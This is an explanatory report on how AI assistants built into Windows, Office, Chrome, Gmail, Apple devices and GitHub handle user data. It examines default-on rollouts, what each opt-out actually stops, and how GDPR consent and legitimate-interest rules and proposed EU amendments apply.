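# Opt-outs and data boundaries for AI built into browsers, operating systems and office software

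## Built-in assistants and what a user can refuse

A built-in assistant is an AI feature that a software maker adds to a program people already have, such as a web browser, an operating system or an office suite. Microsoft builds Copilot into Windows, the Edge browser, Word, Excel and Outlook. Google builds Gemini into Chrome, Gmail and Google Docs. Apple ships a similar set of features, Apple Intelligence, on recent iPhones, iPads and Macs. People typically use these assistants to summarise text and draft replies.

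A standalone chatbot can do much of this too, but the user decides what to paste into it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in AI systems that work on a user's data, describes that older setting as one where a user typed a question, the model answered and the interaction ended. The model opened no outside data and kept nothing afterwards, so a developer could protect privacy by filtering the answer. An assistant that works on someone's mail and files can also leak sensitive text through its searches, the passages it retrieves and the notes it stores for later sessions, so filtering the answer is no longer enough.

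Microsoft offers organisations both a plain chatbot, Copilot Chat, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into the office programs. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, Microsoft 365 Copilot can fetch a user's work files, emails and chats, but Copilot Chat cannot do so by itself. However, Copilot Chat in Edge can draw on an internal company page open in the browser if the user has enabled a setting that gives it access to web pages.

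People can refuse a standalone chatbot by not visiting it, but to refuse a built-in assistant they have to do something, such as turn off a setting, delete a component, label a file or give an instruction. That action may cover less than they intended.

### The spread of built-in assistants, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023 Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine and its Edge browser. A month later it announced Microsoft 365 Copilot, which large companies could buy starting in November. A monthly update in December 2023 added Copilot to many Windows 11 computers. Google has offered Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the user's computer, in desktop Chrome since 2024. Consumer Reports' guide *How to Turn Off AI Tools* covers products from Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Samsung. It lists some features that no setting removes entirely, including the AI-written answers at the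 top of Google's search results.

During 2026 Google extended Gemini in Chrome, a side panel that answers questions about open web pages, to more countries and devices. It reached Latin America, the Middle East and Africa in June (Dent, 2026, *Gemini in Chrome expands further to Latin America and the Middle East*) and desktop users in the UK in July (Gangwar, 2026, *Gemini in Chrome is expanding to even more desktop users*). In August it came to Android phones across the US, where paying subscribers also got a mode that carries out multi-step tasks on websites (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*). The same month Microsoft released a new version of its Copilot app for individuals and changed some of the data rules with it.

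### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee opens a long email thread in Outlook and asks Copilot to summarise it.

The software first gathers context, a step Microsoft calls grounding. Copilot searches for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the service Microsoft's programs use to look up an organisation's mail, files and chats. Besides the thread itself, Microsoft says Copilot can draw on meetings, people, projects and the public web. Copilot cannot retrieve a document that the employee could not open, but this limit may exclude very little for someone who has worked at a company for ten years.

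Other products set different limits on what the assistant can use. Microsoft says that Copilot in the home edition of its office programs uses only the file the person is working in and any other file they point it to. In Chrome, Gemini can use up to ten open tabs in its answers, according to *Google steers Chrome users to Gemini for product details and reviews* (Rijo, 2026).

Next the software builds the prompt, the full text the model will receive, which is much longer than the few words the employee typed. In a technical note on the Copilot app for individuals, Microsoft (2026) lists the prompt's contents as the user's words, the recent conversation and a system message, which contains standing instructions written by Microsoft. Filters screen the prompt for harmful content, and the system then selects a model and determines whether the answer needs a web search.

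When Copilot Chat searches the web, it sends a query of a few words to Bing, which operates outside the protected zone that holds an organisation's Microsoft 365 data. Microsoft gives the example of a user who uploads an internal paper on clean energy strategy and asks whether another company has announced something similar. Copilot does not send the paper to Bing, but the query includes the phrase "clean energy policy", which Copilot took from it. The query carries no user name or company identifier, but it falls under different terms from the prompt, and Microsoft's commitment to keep European customers' data within the EU does not cover it. A simple summary should not need a search. In Microsoft's example of a user who asks about a news article open in Edge, Copilot Chat generates no query.

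The model then runs either on the user's machine or on a server. Microsoft 365 Copilot uses servers. Chrome does some of its work with the local Gemini Nano model and some on Google's servers.

The system may save a copy of an answer before the user sees it. In Copilot Chat, Microsoft logs both prompts and responses in the organisation's mail system so that auditors and lawyers can find them later. Employees can see and delete their chat history, but Microsoft says a deleted message first moves to a holding folder for at least a day. It is permanently deleted only after any retention period has expired and a clean-up job has run, which typically takes another one to seven days. Some assistants also keep a memory, a store of facts about the user that shapes later answers.

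Finally, the maker may use prompts, answers or files to train future models. The summary does not depend on this training, and the employee would not notice whether it happened.

### Who has a say

Four parties have a stake in that summary. The user asked for it. The software maker wrote the program, chose its initial settings and operates the servers. In a workplace, an administrator manages the software for everyone. Microsoft gives administrators a policy that controls whether the Copilot Chat icon appears in Edge's toolbar, and administrators also set how long prompts and answers are kept. The fourth party is everyone else whose words are in the thread. They are not asked to agree to the summary at any step and may never learn of it. Microsoft's guidance on the older Copilot app tells users not to share images of other people without consent, but leaves it to users to comply.

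One company can hold two legal roles in a single request. Microsoft acts as a data processor for prompts and answers in an organisation's account, which means it handles that data on the customer's behalf. It acts as a data controller for the search queries that go to Bing, which means it decides why and how to use the data and is legally responsible for that decision.

A setting's default is its state before anyone changes it. A feature that is on by default is opt-out, because it runs until the user refuses it, while an opt-in feature stays off until the user agrees. The older Copilot app had both kinds. Personalisation was on by default wherever Microsoft offered it, with a notice and a link to turn it off. Analysis of faces and hands in pictures required permission, but agreeing once covered every Copilot feature that takes images. Microsoft did not personalise the app or train on conversations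 in Brazil, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea, Vietnam or mainland China.

### Six things to refuse

Across the steps of the request, a person can object to six things: the model's presence on the disk, its buttons in the interface, the processing of content, the sending of content off the device, retention and personalisation, and training. Someone who has "turned off the AI" may have refused only one of them.

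Removing Chrome's local AI model doesn't turn off the browser's other AI features. The model's files take up about 4 GB. Deleting them by hand neither disables the features that use them nor stops Chrome from downloading them again, according to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (2026). Turning off "On-device AI" in Chrome's settings removes the files and prevents further downloads, but it affects only the features that use the local model. Other AI features "may still run" after the models are removed, according to Google's support page, quoted in Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*. The most visible of these, according to Digital Trends, is the "AI Mode" button in the address bar, which sends queries to Google's servers. A user who removes the model for privacy could end up worse off. The model powers scam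 detection that, by Google's account, works without sending data to the cloud, while the remaining features do send data there.

Removing an assistant's button is the easiest step a user can take and the least effective. A user of Word can take the Copilot icon off the ribbon, the strip of tools above the document, but Microsoft says this "doesn't turn off Copilot", which stays available through the shortcut menu and other routes. Administrators face the same problem on a larger scale, since Microsoft lists an app and five web addresses through which someone with a personal account can reach the consumer version of Copilot. Consumer Reports found that the owner of a Windows 11 Home computer can even uninstall the Microsoft 365 Copilot app and still find Copilot in Word and Excel.

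To stop Copilot from processing documents, the user must clear a box labelled "Enable Copilot". The box applies to one program on one device, so a person with Word and Excel on two laptops must clear four boxes. The setting also applies to everyone else who uses that device. The phone and web versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint have no such box. In Outlook, the equivalent switch applies to the user's account across devices.

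A broader privacy setting, for "experiences that analyze your content", also turns off suggested replies, text predictions and automatic image descriptions. The user can choose between a narrow refusal that leaves other automated analysis of the same text running and a wide one that removes features with little connection to Copilot. Gmail users have a similar choice. Turning off Google's "smart features" setting disables nearly everything related to AI and, Consumer Reports notes, the spelling and grammar check. None of these settings covers past prompts. Microsoft directs users of the current Copilot app to a separate privacy dashboard to delete their whole history.

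Some people accept AI processing as long as their text stays on their own machine. They would accept Chrome's local scam detection but object to AI Mode, whereas someone who objects to any AI processing would refuse both. Controls over what data leaves the machine can also be partial. An organisation can disable web search in Copilot Chat, which stops the queries to Bing, but the prompt still goes to Microsoft's servers, where a model generates the answer.

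The older Copilot app had separate controls for retention and personalisation. Microsoft kept conversations for 18 months by default. Switching personalisation off deleted Copilot's stored memories, but the conversations remained until the user deleted them or the 18 months ended. Personalised advertising had its own setting. Users could not opt out of human review because, Microsoft said, its staff must be able to investigate suspected violations of its rules.

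Much of the public worry is about training, but opting out of it changes the least about what happens during a request. In the older Copilot app, a user could opt out of training and keep personalisation on, and Copilot would still store details from conversations for later use. Microsoft stopped this training with the August 2026 version. It says it does not train foundation models, the large general models behind such products, on prompts, responses or files from the new app, though the app still keeps a chat history.

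Google makes a comparable promise about Gmail. When reports in November 2025 accused the company of training Gemini on private messages, a spokesperson denied it, according to IBTimes UK's *Google's Gemini AI Enters Gmail*. The article also points out that the new Gmail features need access to the contents of the inbox to work. Both statements can be true, because the denial covers training on messages but not processing them to provide these features.

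The promise also depends on which Gemini product receives the text. Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* says that Gemini inside those programs does not train on the user's content and does not store prompts without permission. If someone with a personal account shares an email with the separate Gemini app, or captures it in a screenshot for that app, other terms apply and Google may use it for training.

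"Training" also covers less than many users assume. A company can keep a promise never to train its main AI model on anyone's email and still learn from what people do in their inboxes. Google, for example, says it may use people's interactions with features such as spelling suggestions, in anonymised or aggregated form, to improve those features. Another of its help pages says more broadly that when smart features are on, Google may use a person's data to improve them.

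## AI features switched on by default

People have to opt out of a feature only if it is on by default. The maker chooses the default and can change it later, sometimes without altering any setting that a user or administrator has touched.

### How a default-on rollout works

Software makers often deliver a feature and activate it in two steps. An update puts the code on people's machines with the feature switched off. The code then checks a feature flag, a switch that the maker controls from its servers. The maker turns the flag on for a small share of users, watches for faults and complaints, and widens the group. Two colleagues with the same version of a program can therefore see different features. A web service such as Gmail needs no update on the user's side.

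Changes to business software also tend to arrive in stages. GitHub, the code-hosting service that Microsoft owns, applied a new default for AI models over about a week, according to its *Global model policy generally available* (2026), so customers got it on different days. Microsoft staged the automatic installation of its Microsoft 365 Copilot app based on each organisation's release channel, or update schedule. According to Microsoft's explanation, as reproduced by Tuta, an email provider that competes with Outlook, the version of the office programs that triggers the installation reached the fastest channel in early December 2025 and a monthly channel in January 2026. Computers on the semi-annual channel do not install the app automatically.

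Defaults also vary by region. In its notice to administrators, Microsoft (2026) exempts customers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A firm in London therefore gets the app unless its administrator opts out, while a firm in Dublin with the same licence does not get it by default.

Administrators can enable a policy, disable it or leave it unconfigured. If they leave it unconfigured, the software follows a default set by its maker. If the maker changes that default, a feature can turn on in every organisation that hasn't configured the policy.

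### GitHub Copilot and the meaning of "unconfigured"

GitHub Copilot is an assistant for programmers, separate from the Copilot in Word and Outlook. It suggests code, reviews changes and carries out programming tasks. Companies buy it as Copilot Business or Copilot Enterprise, and a large customer may have one enterprise account with several organisations under it.

In November 2025, GitHub still disabled features by default when an enterprise had not configured a policy for them. It fixed a fault that had let organisations turn on such features before their enterprise had made a decision (GitHub, 2025). GitHub said it wanted to keep the features restricted unless an enterprise administrator explicitly enabled or delegated them. It did not change features that organisations had already turned on, to avoid disrupting their work.

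GitHub began moving from opt-in to opt-out during 2026, starting with models. Until then, administrators had to enable each new model by hand. In July, according to GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026), the company gave them 28 days to opt out of a new policy that would turn released models on by default. Enforcement began on 26 August. Models that nobody had configured are now labelled "Delegate to default policy", and all of them switch on or off when the default changes. Models that an administrator had turned on or off kept their settings.

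On 24 September GitHub announced the same approach for features, again with 28 days' notice. Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026) describes three options. The default, "Enabled", makes current and future features available to users. "Disabled" keeps current features off and requires an administrator to approve each future one. "Let organizations decide" leaves the choice to the organizations one level down. Convective's *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*, a consultancy's advice to administrators, quotes GitHub's documentation: "if you don't take action, unconfigured features will be enabled on October 22."

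Suppose a company's administrator disabled Copilot's code review in the spring but never set the policy for MCP servers. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect an assistant to outside tools and data. Under the new rule, code review stays off because the administrator disabled it, but MCP servers turn on. The administrator may have left the MCP policy unset on purpose, knowing that in 2025 this kept a feature off, but GitHub's system cannot distinguish that decision from an oversight.

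The policy covers the released features on one settings page, plus code review and MCP servers. Digital Matters notes that neither the announcement nor the documentation lists every item on that page, although a banner showed administrators how many of their policies were unconfigured. Features in preview remain opt-in. GitHub also excluded a setting that stores a programmer's local sessions in the cloud, and two policies that restrict Copilot to certain models to control data location or comply with US government security rules.

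If the enterprise picks "Let organizations decide", the choice may still go unmade, because each organisation has its own default for whatever its owner has left unconfigured. Convective warns that the change then "lands quietly in the teams with the least oversight". It advises administrators to tell every organisation's owner about the date of the change and never to leave the MCP policy to a default. Convective sells help with such settings, but its advice follows from the way the policy works.

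The start date was unclear. GitHub had scheduled a gradual rollout to begin on 22 October, but its documentation that day still described the feature policy as not currently active, according to Makhana Mornings' *GitHub Copilot’s defaults need a deliberate decision* (2026). Administrators had to check their own accounts to find out whether anything had changed.

Refusing the default creates work later. GitHub is retiring ten models between 16 November and 18 December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements*. Their replacements switch on by default, but an administrator who refused the default has to approve them by hand. Policies can also become less precise over time. In August GitHub (2026) announced that its cloud agent, which carries out programming tasks, would share a single policy with the chat on its website and in its mobile app, making it harder to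 allow the chat but refuse the agent.

GitHub acknowledged part of the problem when it began enforcing the model policy. It said it was considering removing the delegated state and requiring an explicit decision, so that policies would no longer be inferred.

### Apple Intelligence: activation by system update

When Apple first released Apple Intelligence in late 2024, users had to turn the features on. Apple changed this default in January 2025 with iOS 18.3 and macOS 15.3, which turned the features on when users set up their updated devices. Users could turn them off in the "Apple Intelligence & Siri" settings, according to Apple's release notes, quoted in MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia 15.3 and iOS 18.3 Enable Apple Intelligence Automatically* (2025).

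Penn Information Systems & Computing, the University of Pennsylvania's IT department, pointed out that the Mac update also contained security fixes. Skipping the update was therefore not a sensible way to avoid the AI features. The department suggested that administrators consider restricting Apple Intelligence on university-owned computers.

Apple would apparently leave notification summaries off by default, heise's *Apple switches Apple Intelligence on automatically in future* reported. Apple had already suspended them for news apps after they produced false headlines. The next update, however, switched Apple Intelligence back on for some people who had turned it off, according to heise's *iOS 18.3.1 and macOS 15.3.1*.

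### Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet

GitHub and Apple announced the change themselves. In *Thele v. Google*, filed in a federal court in California on 11 November 2025, two users allege that Google made such a change without telling them. They claim that people had to opt in to Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet until about 10 October. Google then allegedly turned it on for all users, Zhou reported in *Google Sued for Allegedly Using Gemini AI Tool* (2025). According to *Google Hit with Data Privacy Lawsuit After ‘Secretly’ Turning On Gemini AI*, the plaintiffs said Google did this "secretly" and sued under federal and Californian laws on stored messages, wiretapping and computer access.

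Google denied wrongdoing. According to Law360's *Thele v. Google LLC*, it asked the court in January 2026 to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs did not allege that anyone had accessed their data or that they had suffered harm.

On 7 July, Judge Noel Wise dismissed the consumer lawsuit against Google over Gemini data tracking because the plaintiffs had not shown a concrete injury, which US federal courts require to hear a case. They had described what Gemini could read but had not identified anything it had read. Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026) quotes her observation that they had not noticed their data being used in targeted advertisements or personalised suggestions. She gave them 21 days to amend and refile the complaint.

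The ruling shows how hard the change is to challenge, though it does not settle whether Google changed the default as the plaintiffs describe or whether it could lawfully do so. Users normally have no record of which messages an assistant has opened, so they would struggle to supply the missing evidence. The judge also refused to consider an order against future processing because, as Wen explains on a law firm's blog about class actions, the plaintiffs could remove any future risk by disabling the feature. By that reasoning, an off switch helps the feature's maker in court even if few people find it.

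### Copilot's spread through Windows and Microsoft's partial retreat

Microsoft added Copilot to Windows through many small changes. Mozilla's *Old habits die hard* lists a Copilot key on new laptops, an icon pinned to the taskbar of Windows 11 PCs, and plans to put Copilot in the notification centre, the Settings app and File Explorer. Its main objection is to the automatic installation of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app "with no prompt and no consent".

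Mozilla makes Firefox, which competes with Microsoft's Edge, and its post promotes Firefox's own switch for blocking AI features. Mozilla's account of the installation still matches Microsoft's notice to administrators, which says that installation is on by default and needs no action from the user. Mozilla does not mention that administrators could opt out. It also claims, without evidence, that Microsoft let its AI gather data before people had a choice, but an installed app has not necessarily processed any data.

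Microsoft partly changed course on 20 March 2026, promising to be "more intentional" about Copilot and to remove unnecessary entry points, starting with Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Dials Back Copilot* (2026) reported that users had repeatedly complained about clutter in these apps, and that AI features working in the background remained on the Windows roadmap. Microsoft (2026) reported that the "Ask Copilot" button had gone from Snipping Tool and Photos by 1 May. In Notepad, the company replaced the Copilot icon with a "Writing Tools" label, which makes the function clearer to users but does not remove it.

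Neowin reported that a technical fault, not the complaints, had stopped the automatic installation in March. In June, Microsoft (2025) updated its original notice to say that installation would resume, rolling out from mid-June to mid-July. The company was again adding the Copilot app to office computers by default within three months of promising fewer Copilot buttons.

### What experiments on defaults have found

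Makers have good reason to care which setting is the default. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked people who had taken an online health survey whether the researchers could contact them about further surveys. About 48% agreed when they had to tick an empty box to be contacted. When they instead had to tick the box to refuse, about 96% left it empty and so counted as agreeing.

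Those two groups differed in both wording and default, so the researchers ran a second experiment to separate the effects. Wording and default each had an effect, and the effects were additive. A software maker that combines a favourable default with favourable wording can therefore expect more agreement than either would produce alone.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants in *When and why defaults influence decisions*. Defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). If half of people would accept a yes-or-no option when they have to opt in, an effect of that size corresponds to roughly three quarters accepting it when they have to opt out. Results varied a good deal, with several studies finding no significant effect and two finding the reverse.

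The meta-analysis found larger effects in consumer decisions than in environmental ones. Defaults also worked better when people saw them as a recommendation, or as something they already had and would be giving up. Both could apply to an AI feature that comes switched on in familiar software. Effort also matters. The survey participants could see the box in front of them, whereas an iPhone owner must know that a switch exists and find it in the settings.

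None of these experiments tested AI assistants, for which the effect may be larger or smaller. People with firm views are more likely to override a default, and many people have firm views about AI. An administrator whose job includes reviewing software policies may also behave differently from someone filling in a web form.

### Why high usage does not show that people wanted a feature

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 40 would choose a certain AI feature if asked, 20 would refuse it and 40 would have no opinion. If only one in ten people who disagree with the default changes the setting, four people will have the feature on under opt-in and 98 under opt-out. Neither figure is close to the 40 who wanted it.

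Usage counts help a little, but they can include activity that nobody chose. A summary shown above an email may count as a use even if the recipient doesn't read it. According to GitHub's *Simplified Copilot model enablement experience for individual users* (2026), individual subscribers can pick a model or let Copilot choose one in "Auto mode", so a new model's share of requests can rise because GitHub's software selected it.

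Companies could get better evidence by giving random groups different defaults and seeing who changes them, or by asking every user to choose before the feature starts. They could also turn the feature off for a while and count how many people turn it back on. They already have the means to run such tests, because feature flags let them give different users different settings.

Sales are also a rough indication of demand, since people buy computers for many reasons and may like a free feature without paying extra for it. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that AI features and Copilot+ PCs, which Microsoft markets for AI, did not lift Windows sales over the holiday season. These sales figures do not support the idea that high usage reflects strong demand.

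### The case for default-on

Defenders of switching AI features on by default argue that most people never explore their settings, so an opt-in feature goes unused even by those it would help. GitHub said that giving individual users new models without a visit to the settings page "reduces friction". GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models* makes a similar point about companies, whose staff get the latest models without waiting for an administrator. The retirement of ten models within about a month suggests that this waiting can be a real drawback.

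But the same inattention keeps people from finding the off switch. If users cannot be expected to discover a feature in the settings, their failure to disable it there is weak evidence that they accept it. Asking them once, when the feature first appears, would inform them and leave the decision to them. Answering takes some attention, though, and a product with dozens of AI features could not ask about each one without training people to dismiss the questions. This is more of a problem for GitHub's list of models than for Apple Intelligence, because Apple already controls the whole set with one switch and shows new users a series of setup screens.

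A second argument for turning AI features on by default is that some of them protect users. Chrome's local scam detection is most useful to people who would never look for it, and an opt-in version would mainly reach cautious users. The argument is strong for this kind of feature, but it does not apply to a tool that drafts replies, because users are no less safe if that tool stays off until they are asked about it. A company that puts protective and convenience features behind one switch weakens its case for turning them on by default, since users must then accept both or give up both.

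Makers can also argue that opt-in rates understate interest, and an experiment on organ donation supports this. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would be donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. In a third group, which had to choose without a default, 79% agreed, much closer to the opt-out rate than the opt-in rate.

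That finding depends on the subject. Organ donation has wide support, and many supporters have simply never registered. Finding out whether AI summaries are similar requires asking people about AI summaries. The complaints that preceded Microsoft's retreat suggest that at least some of its Copilot buttons did not have similar support. Making people choose, as in the third group, is a way to measure interest without presuming the answer.

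The last common defence, that anyone can reverse the default, works for a button or an unused model but less well for a feature that reads mail, because switching it off in December does not undo what it processed in October. In a company, the person affected may not control the setting. In an example from Makhana Mornings, an administrator elsewhere in the company sets the policies for an engineering team in Bengaluru. The team's lead can explain why a project needs a feature but cannot approve it, and the administrator may not know the project. If neither acts, GitHub's default stays in place.

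### Whether every feature deserves the same default

The case for turning a feature on by default is strongest when the feature protects people, runs locally, stores no data and stops completely when switched off. It weakens as a feature reads more private material, sends it to a server, stores it or acts on it. Local scam detection and an assistant that searches a whole mailbox differ greatly on these measures, so there is little reason to give them the same default just because a maker sells both as AI.

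Whether a feature should be on by default depends on more than its access to private content. Spam filters read every incoming message by default, and few people object. They have a narrow purpose that nearly every recipient shares, and most people would not benefit from them if they had to find them first. A general assistant can summarise, search and draft from the same messages, and its maker can add further uses later, so people who accept the first use may not have considered the others.

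Makers already draw some of these distinctions. GitHub keeps preview features opt-in and leaves cloud storage of local sessions out of its new default. It also excludes models that its data retention agreement does not cover, whatever default the customer has chosen. Apple apparently kept notification summaries off because of errors, not privacy. Makers can therefore sort features by risk and ask for a decision about the riskier ones.

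GitHub's treatment of MCP servers seems inconsistent with its other exceptions. These servers connect Copilot to outside tools and data, which extends its reach more than most of the features on the settings page do, yet the policy allowing them is switched on if an administrator does nothing. The policy should require an explicit choice under the standard GitHub applies to data retention.

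## What counts as consent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines consent in Article 4(11) as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, given through a statement or another clear action. Leaving a setting unchanged therefore does not count as consent to what it controls. Article 7 also requires companies to be able to prove they obtained consent, and to make withdrawing it as easy as giving it.

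Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing personal data. An assistant that is on by default can therefore be lawful, but whoever is responsible for the data needs a ground other than consent, often "legitimate interests".

### The conditions of valid consent

People give consent freely only if they can refuse without being penalized. Article 7(4) singles out companies that make a service conditional on consent to processing the service doesn't need. If an email program opened only after the user let its assistant study old messages, that consent probably wouldn't be freely given, because the program can deliver mail without studying them. But a user who won't let the assistant read a message can't reasonably expect a summary of it. Gmail's "smart features" setting falls between these two cases, because turning it off also turns off the spelling and grammar check.

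The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considers consent from employees problematic in most cases because employees depend on their employer and may fear the consequences of refusing. An employee whose whole team uses an AI assistant may not feel free to turn it off, even if the off switch works.

Specific consent is given for a stated purpose. Someone who lets an assistant summarise a thread has not agreed to let it build a lasting profile of their writing style from it. Under the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the law, consent is presumed not to be free if people cannot agree separately to different data processing operations where separate consent would be appropriate. The condition that separate consent be appropriate leaves room for argument about how finely a company must divide its requests.

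To make an informed choice, people need to know at least who is responsible for their data and what it will be used for. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent also call for telling them what type of data is collected and that they can withdraw consent. "We use your data to improve your experience" is too vague for an AI assistant, since it could mean reading one email, remembering its contents or training a model on it.

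The leading case on unambiguous consent involved Planet49, which ran an online lottery in Germany in 2013 and showed entrants a pre-ticked box allowing advertising cookies. A German consumer federation sued, and in October 2019 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the box did not produce valid consent, because someone who leaves a tick in place may not have read the text beside it or even noticed the box. Pressing the button to enter the lottery did not count as agreeing to cookies either. An AI assistant setting that is on by default works like the pre-ticked box, and pressing "Continue" after a software update is much like pressing the lottery's button.

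The last condition, easy withdrawal, is judged by comparing the steps for giving consent with the steps for withdrawing it. Copilot's memory in Microsoft 365 is on by default. According to Microsoft's instructions, a user who wants to turn off saved memories opens a settings menu, then chat settings, then personalisation, then the list of saved memories, and moves a switch. This isn't strictly withdrawal, because the user never agreed, but a company that had asked for consent with one click would struggle to defend requiring so many steps to withdraw it.

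Article 25 applies whichever legal ground a company uses. It requires a product to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each purpose, and it covers how long the company stores the data and who can see it. A company can meet this requirement fairly easily if its assistant waits until someone presses "Summarise", but it needs a stronger justification if the assistant reads the whole mailbox in advance in case the user asks a question later.

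### Legitimate interests and the right to object

Consent is always opt-in. Legitimate interests, the ground in Article 6(1)(f), allow a company to make a feature opt-out.

The company must first show that it has a genuine and lawful interest, such as offering a useful product. It must also show that it needs the processing to pursue that interest and could not reasonably achieve the same result in a less intrusive way. Finally, it must weigh its interest against the interests and reasonable expectations of the people affected. A summary the user requests passes these tests more easily than a profile the assistant compiles in the background.

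A person who objects under Article 21 gives reasons relating to their own situation. The company must then stop processing the data unless it demonstrates compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. If it has no such grounds, the person can also have the data erased. Objections to direct marketing need no reasons, and the company cannot override them. Companies must tell people about the right to object clearly and separately from other information. An off switch that people can use without giving reasons offers them more than Article 21 requires, provided it stops the processing and doesn't just hide a button.

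Courts have ruled differently on different uses of data. In July 2023 the Court of Justice held that Meta could not rely on legitimate interest to personalise advertising on Facebook without users' consent, because users could not reasonably expect it. In May 2025 a higher regional court in Cologne, in urgent proceedings, refused to stop Meta from relying on legitimate interest to train AI on adults' public posts. Meta had given users a form to object. The Cologne decision gives only limited support for letting an assistant study a mailbox without consent, because people expect far more privacy in their email than in a public post.

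### Enhanced Personalization: one switch for several kinds of data

Microsoft 365 Copilot's Enhanced Personalization control raises the question of how specific consent needs to be. Microsoft introduced it in May 2025 to prepare for future features based on people's communications, according to Topedia Blog's *New Microsoft 365 Copilot data processing control for Enhanced Personalization* (2025). Administrators could configure it before those features existed. That September, Microsoft announced "communication memory", which would summarise emails, chats and meeting transcripts into a running record of highlights. According to itelio's *Enhanced Personalization via Communication Memory in Copilot*, a copy of Microsoft's notice, the feature would be on by default for people with a Copilot licence, and its summaries "may occasionally be inaccurate".

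In October 2026 the Enhanced Personalization control began to cover a feature called Work Insights. The feature learns from a user's Teams chats, Outlook emails, transcripts and profile, and from outside systems connected to Microsoft 365, according to Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (2026). Users of Copilot Premium get it unless an administrator has changed the setting. Administrators can turn off Enhanced Personalization for everyone or for a chosen group, but they cannot turn off Work Insights alone. Users can also turn off personalisation, but only as a whole.

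Microsoft's descriptions are largely consistent with this. Microsoft's *The End of Starting Over*, published in November 2026, says the administrators' control is on by default, and that users can turn personalisation on or off and clear their saved memories and custom instructions. While the memory feature was still in preview, Microsoft listed separate user switches for custom instructions, saved memories and chat history. These switches covered only what users had told Copilot, so they would not have let anyone exclude email while keeping the rest. Microsoft also said at the time that administrators could not restrict what kind of information went into memory.

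Users can ask Copilot what it has stored about them and tell it to forget a detail. This helps them correct mistakes, but only after Copilot has stored the detail, and only if they know the option exists.

Microsoft says it uses private communications "with consent provided from enabling this control". But the control is on by default, and an administrator operates it, not the people who wrote the messages. Under *Planet49*, this would not count as consent from employees, whether or not it was specific enough. Microsoft may only mean that its customer, the employer, has authorised the processing. A data processor does need its customer's instructions, but an employer's instruction does not supply an employee's consent. An employer relying on consent would also have to prove it, and during the preview Microsoft's audit log did not record personalisation actions.

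Microsoft can argue that the consent is specific, because it says it uses the data only to make each person's own tools more efficient and personal, and does not share it with other users. Email would then be a new source of data for an old purpose. But someone who is happy for Copilot to remember that they like short answers may object to it studying their email. Because a single switch controls both, they can stop Copilot studying their email only if they also give up its memory of their preferences. Microsoft also recognises that a new source matters. When it extended personalisation to chat history, it told administrators that this "changes how existing customer data is processed".

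The bundling is also hard to justify as technically necessary. According to Topedia Blog, Copilot Basic users get a version of Enhanced Personalization that uses no work content, so Microsoft already runs the version a cautious Premium user might want. An employer relying on legitimate interests would have to explain why that less intrusive version was not enough.

Turning the feature off has limited effect. When Topedia Blog disabled it and asked Copilot what it knew from work content, Copilot ignored the stored memory but still answered from the user's work data. To delete what Copilot has remembered, a user must delete saved memories and separately switch off personalisation from chat history, according to Microsoft guidance from February 2026. If the user switches personalisation back on within 30 days, the deleted inferences return. Since October, an employer can also keep earlier versions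 of memories that a user has edited or deleted, according to *Microsoft Purview Retention Policies for Copilot Memory* (Asböck, 2026).

### Proposed changes to EU law

The EU may soon write the legitimate-interests route for AI into the GDPR. The European Commission proposed this on 19 November 2025 in a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. According to a summary by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, a new Article 88c would set out when companies could rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, and would give people an unconditional right to object.

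The governments rejected the article in an April 2026 draft (Agence Europe, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*), but had accepted a version of it by 21 October, when they announced their position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Cornelißen explains in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected. The right to object under Article 21 would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground. But if the final law relies on Article 21 as it stands, companies could override some objections, which they could not do under the Commission's version.

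Much of the debate concerns training, but the proposal also covers the operation of AI systems, so it could apply to an assistant that reads mail. It would make an opt-out design easier to defend, but it would not settle whether a particular assistant passes the balancing test. Sensitive data could cause difficulties, because the Council would allow health details and similar information in training data only if they were there incidentally. A company that found them would have to delete them or, if it could not, keep them out of the system's answers.

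The Council also wants to change the rules for cookie banners, which come from a separate law, the ePrivacy Directive. Users could refuse with one click, and a site could not ask again for the same purpose for at least four months. The Commission had proposed six months, and Germany argued for three, Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position.

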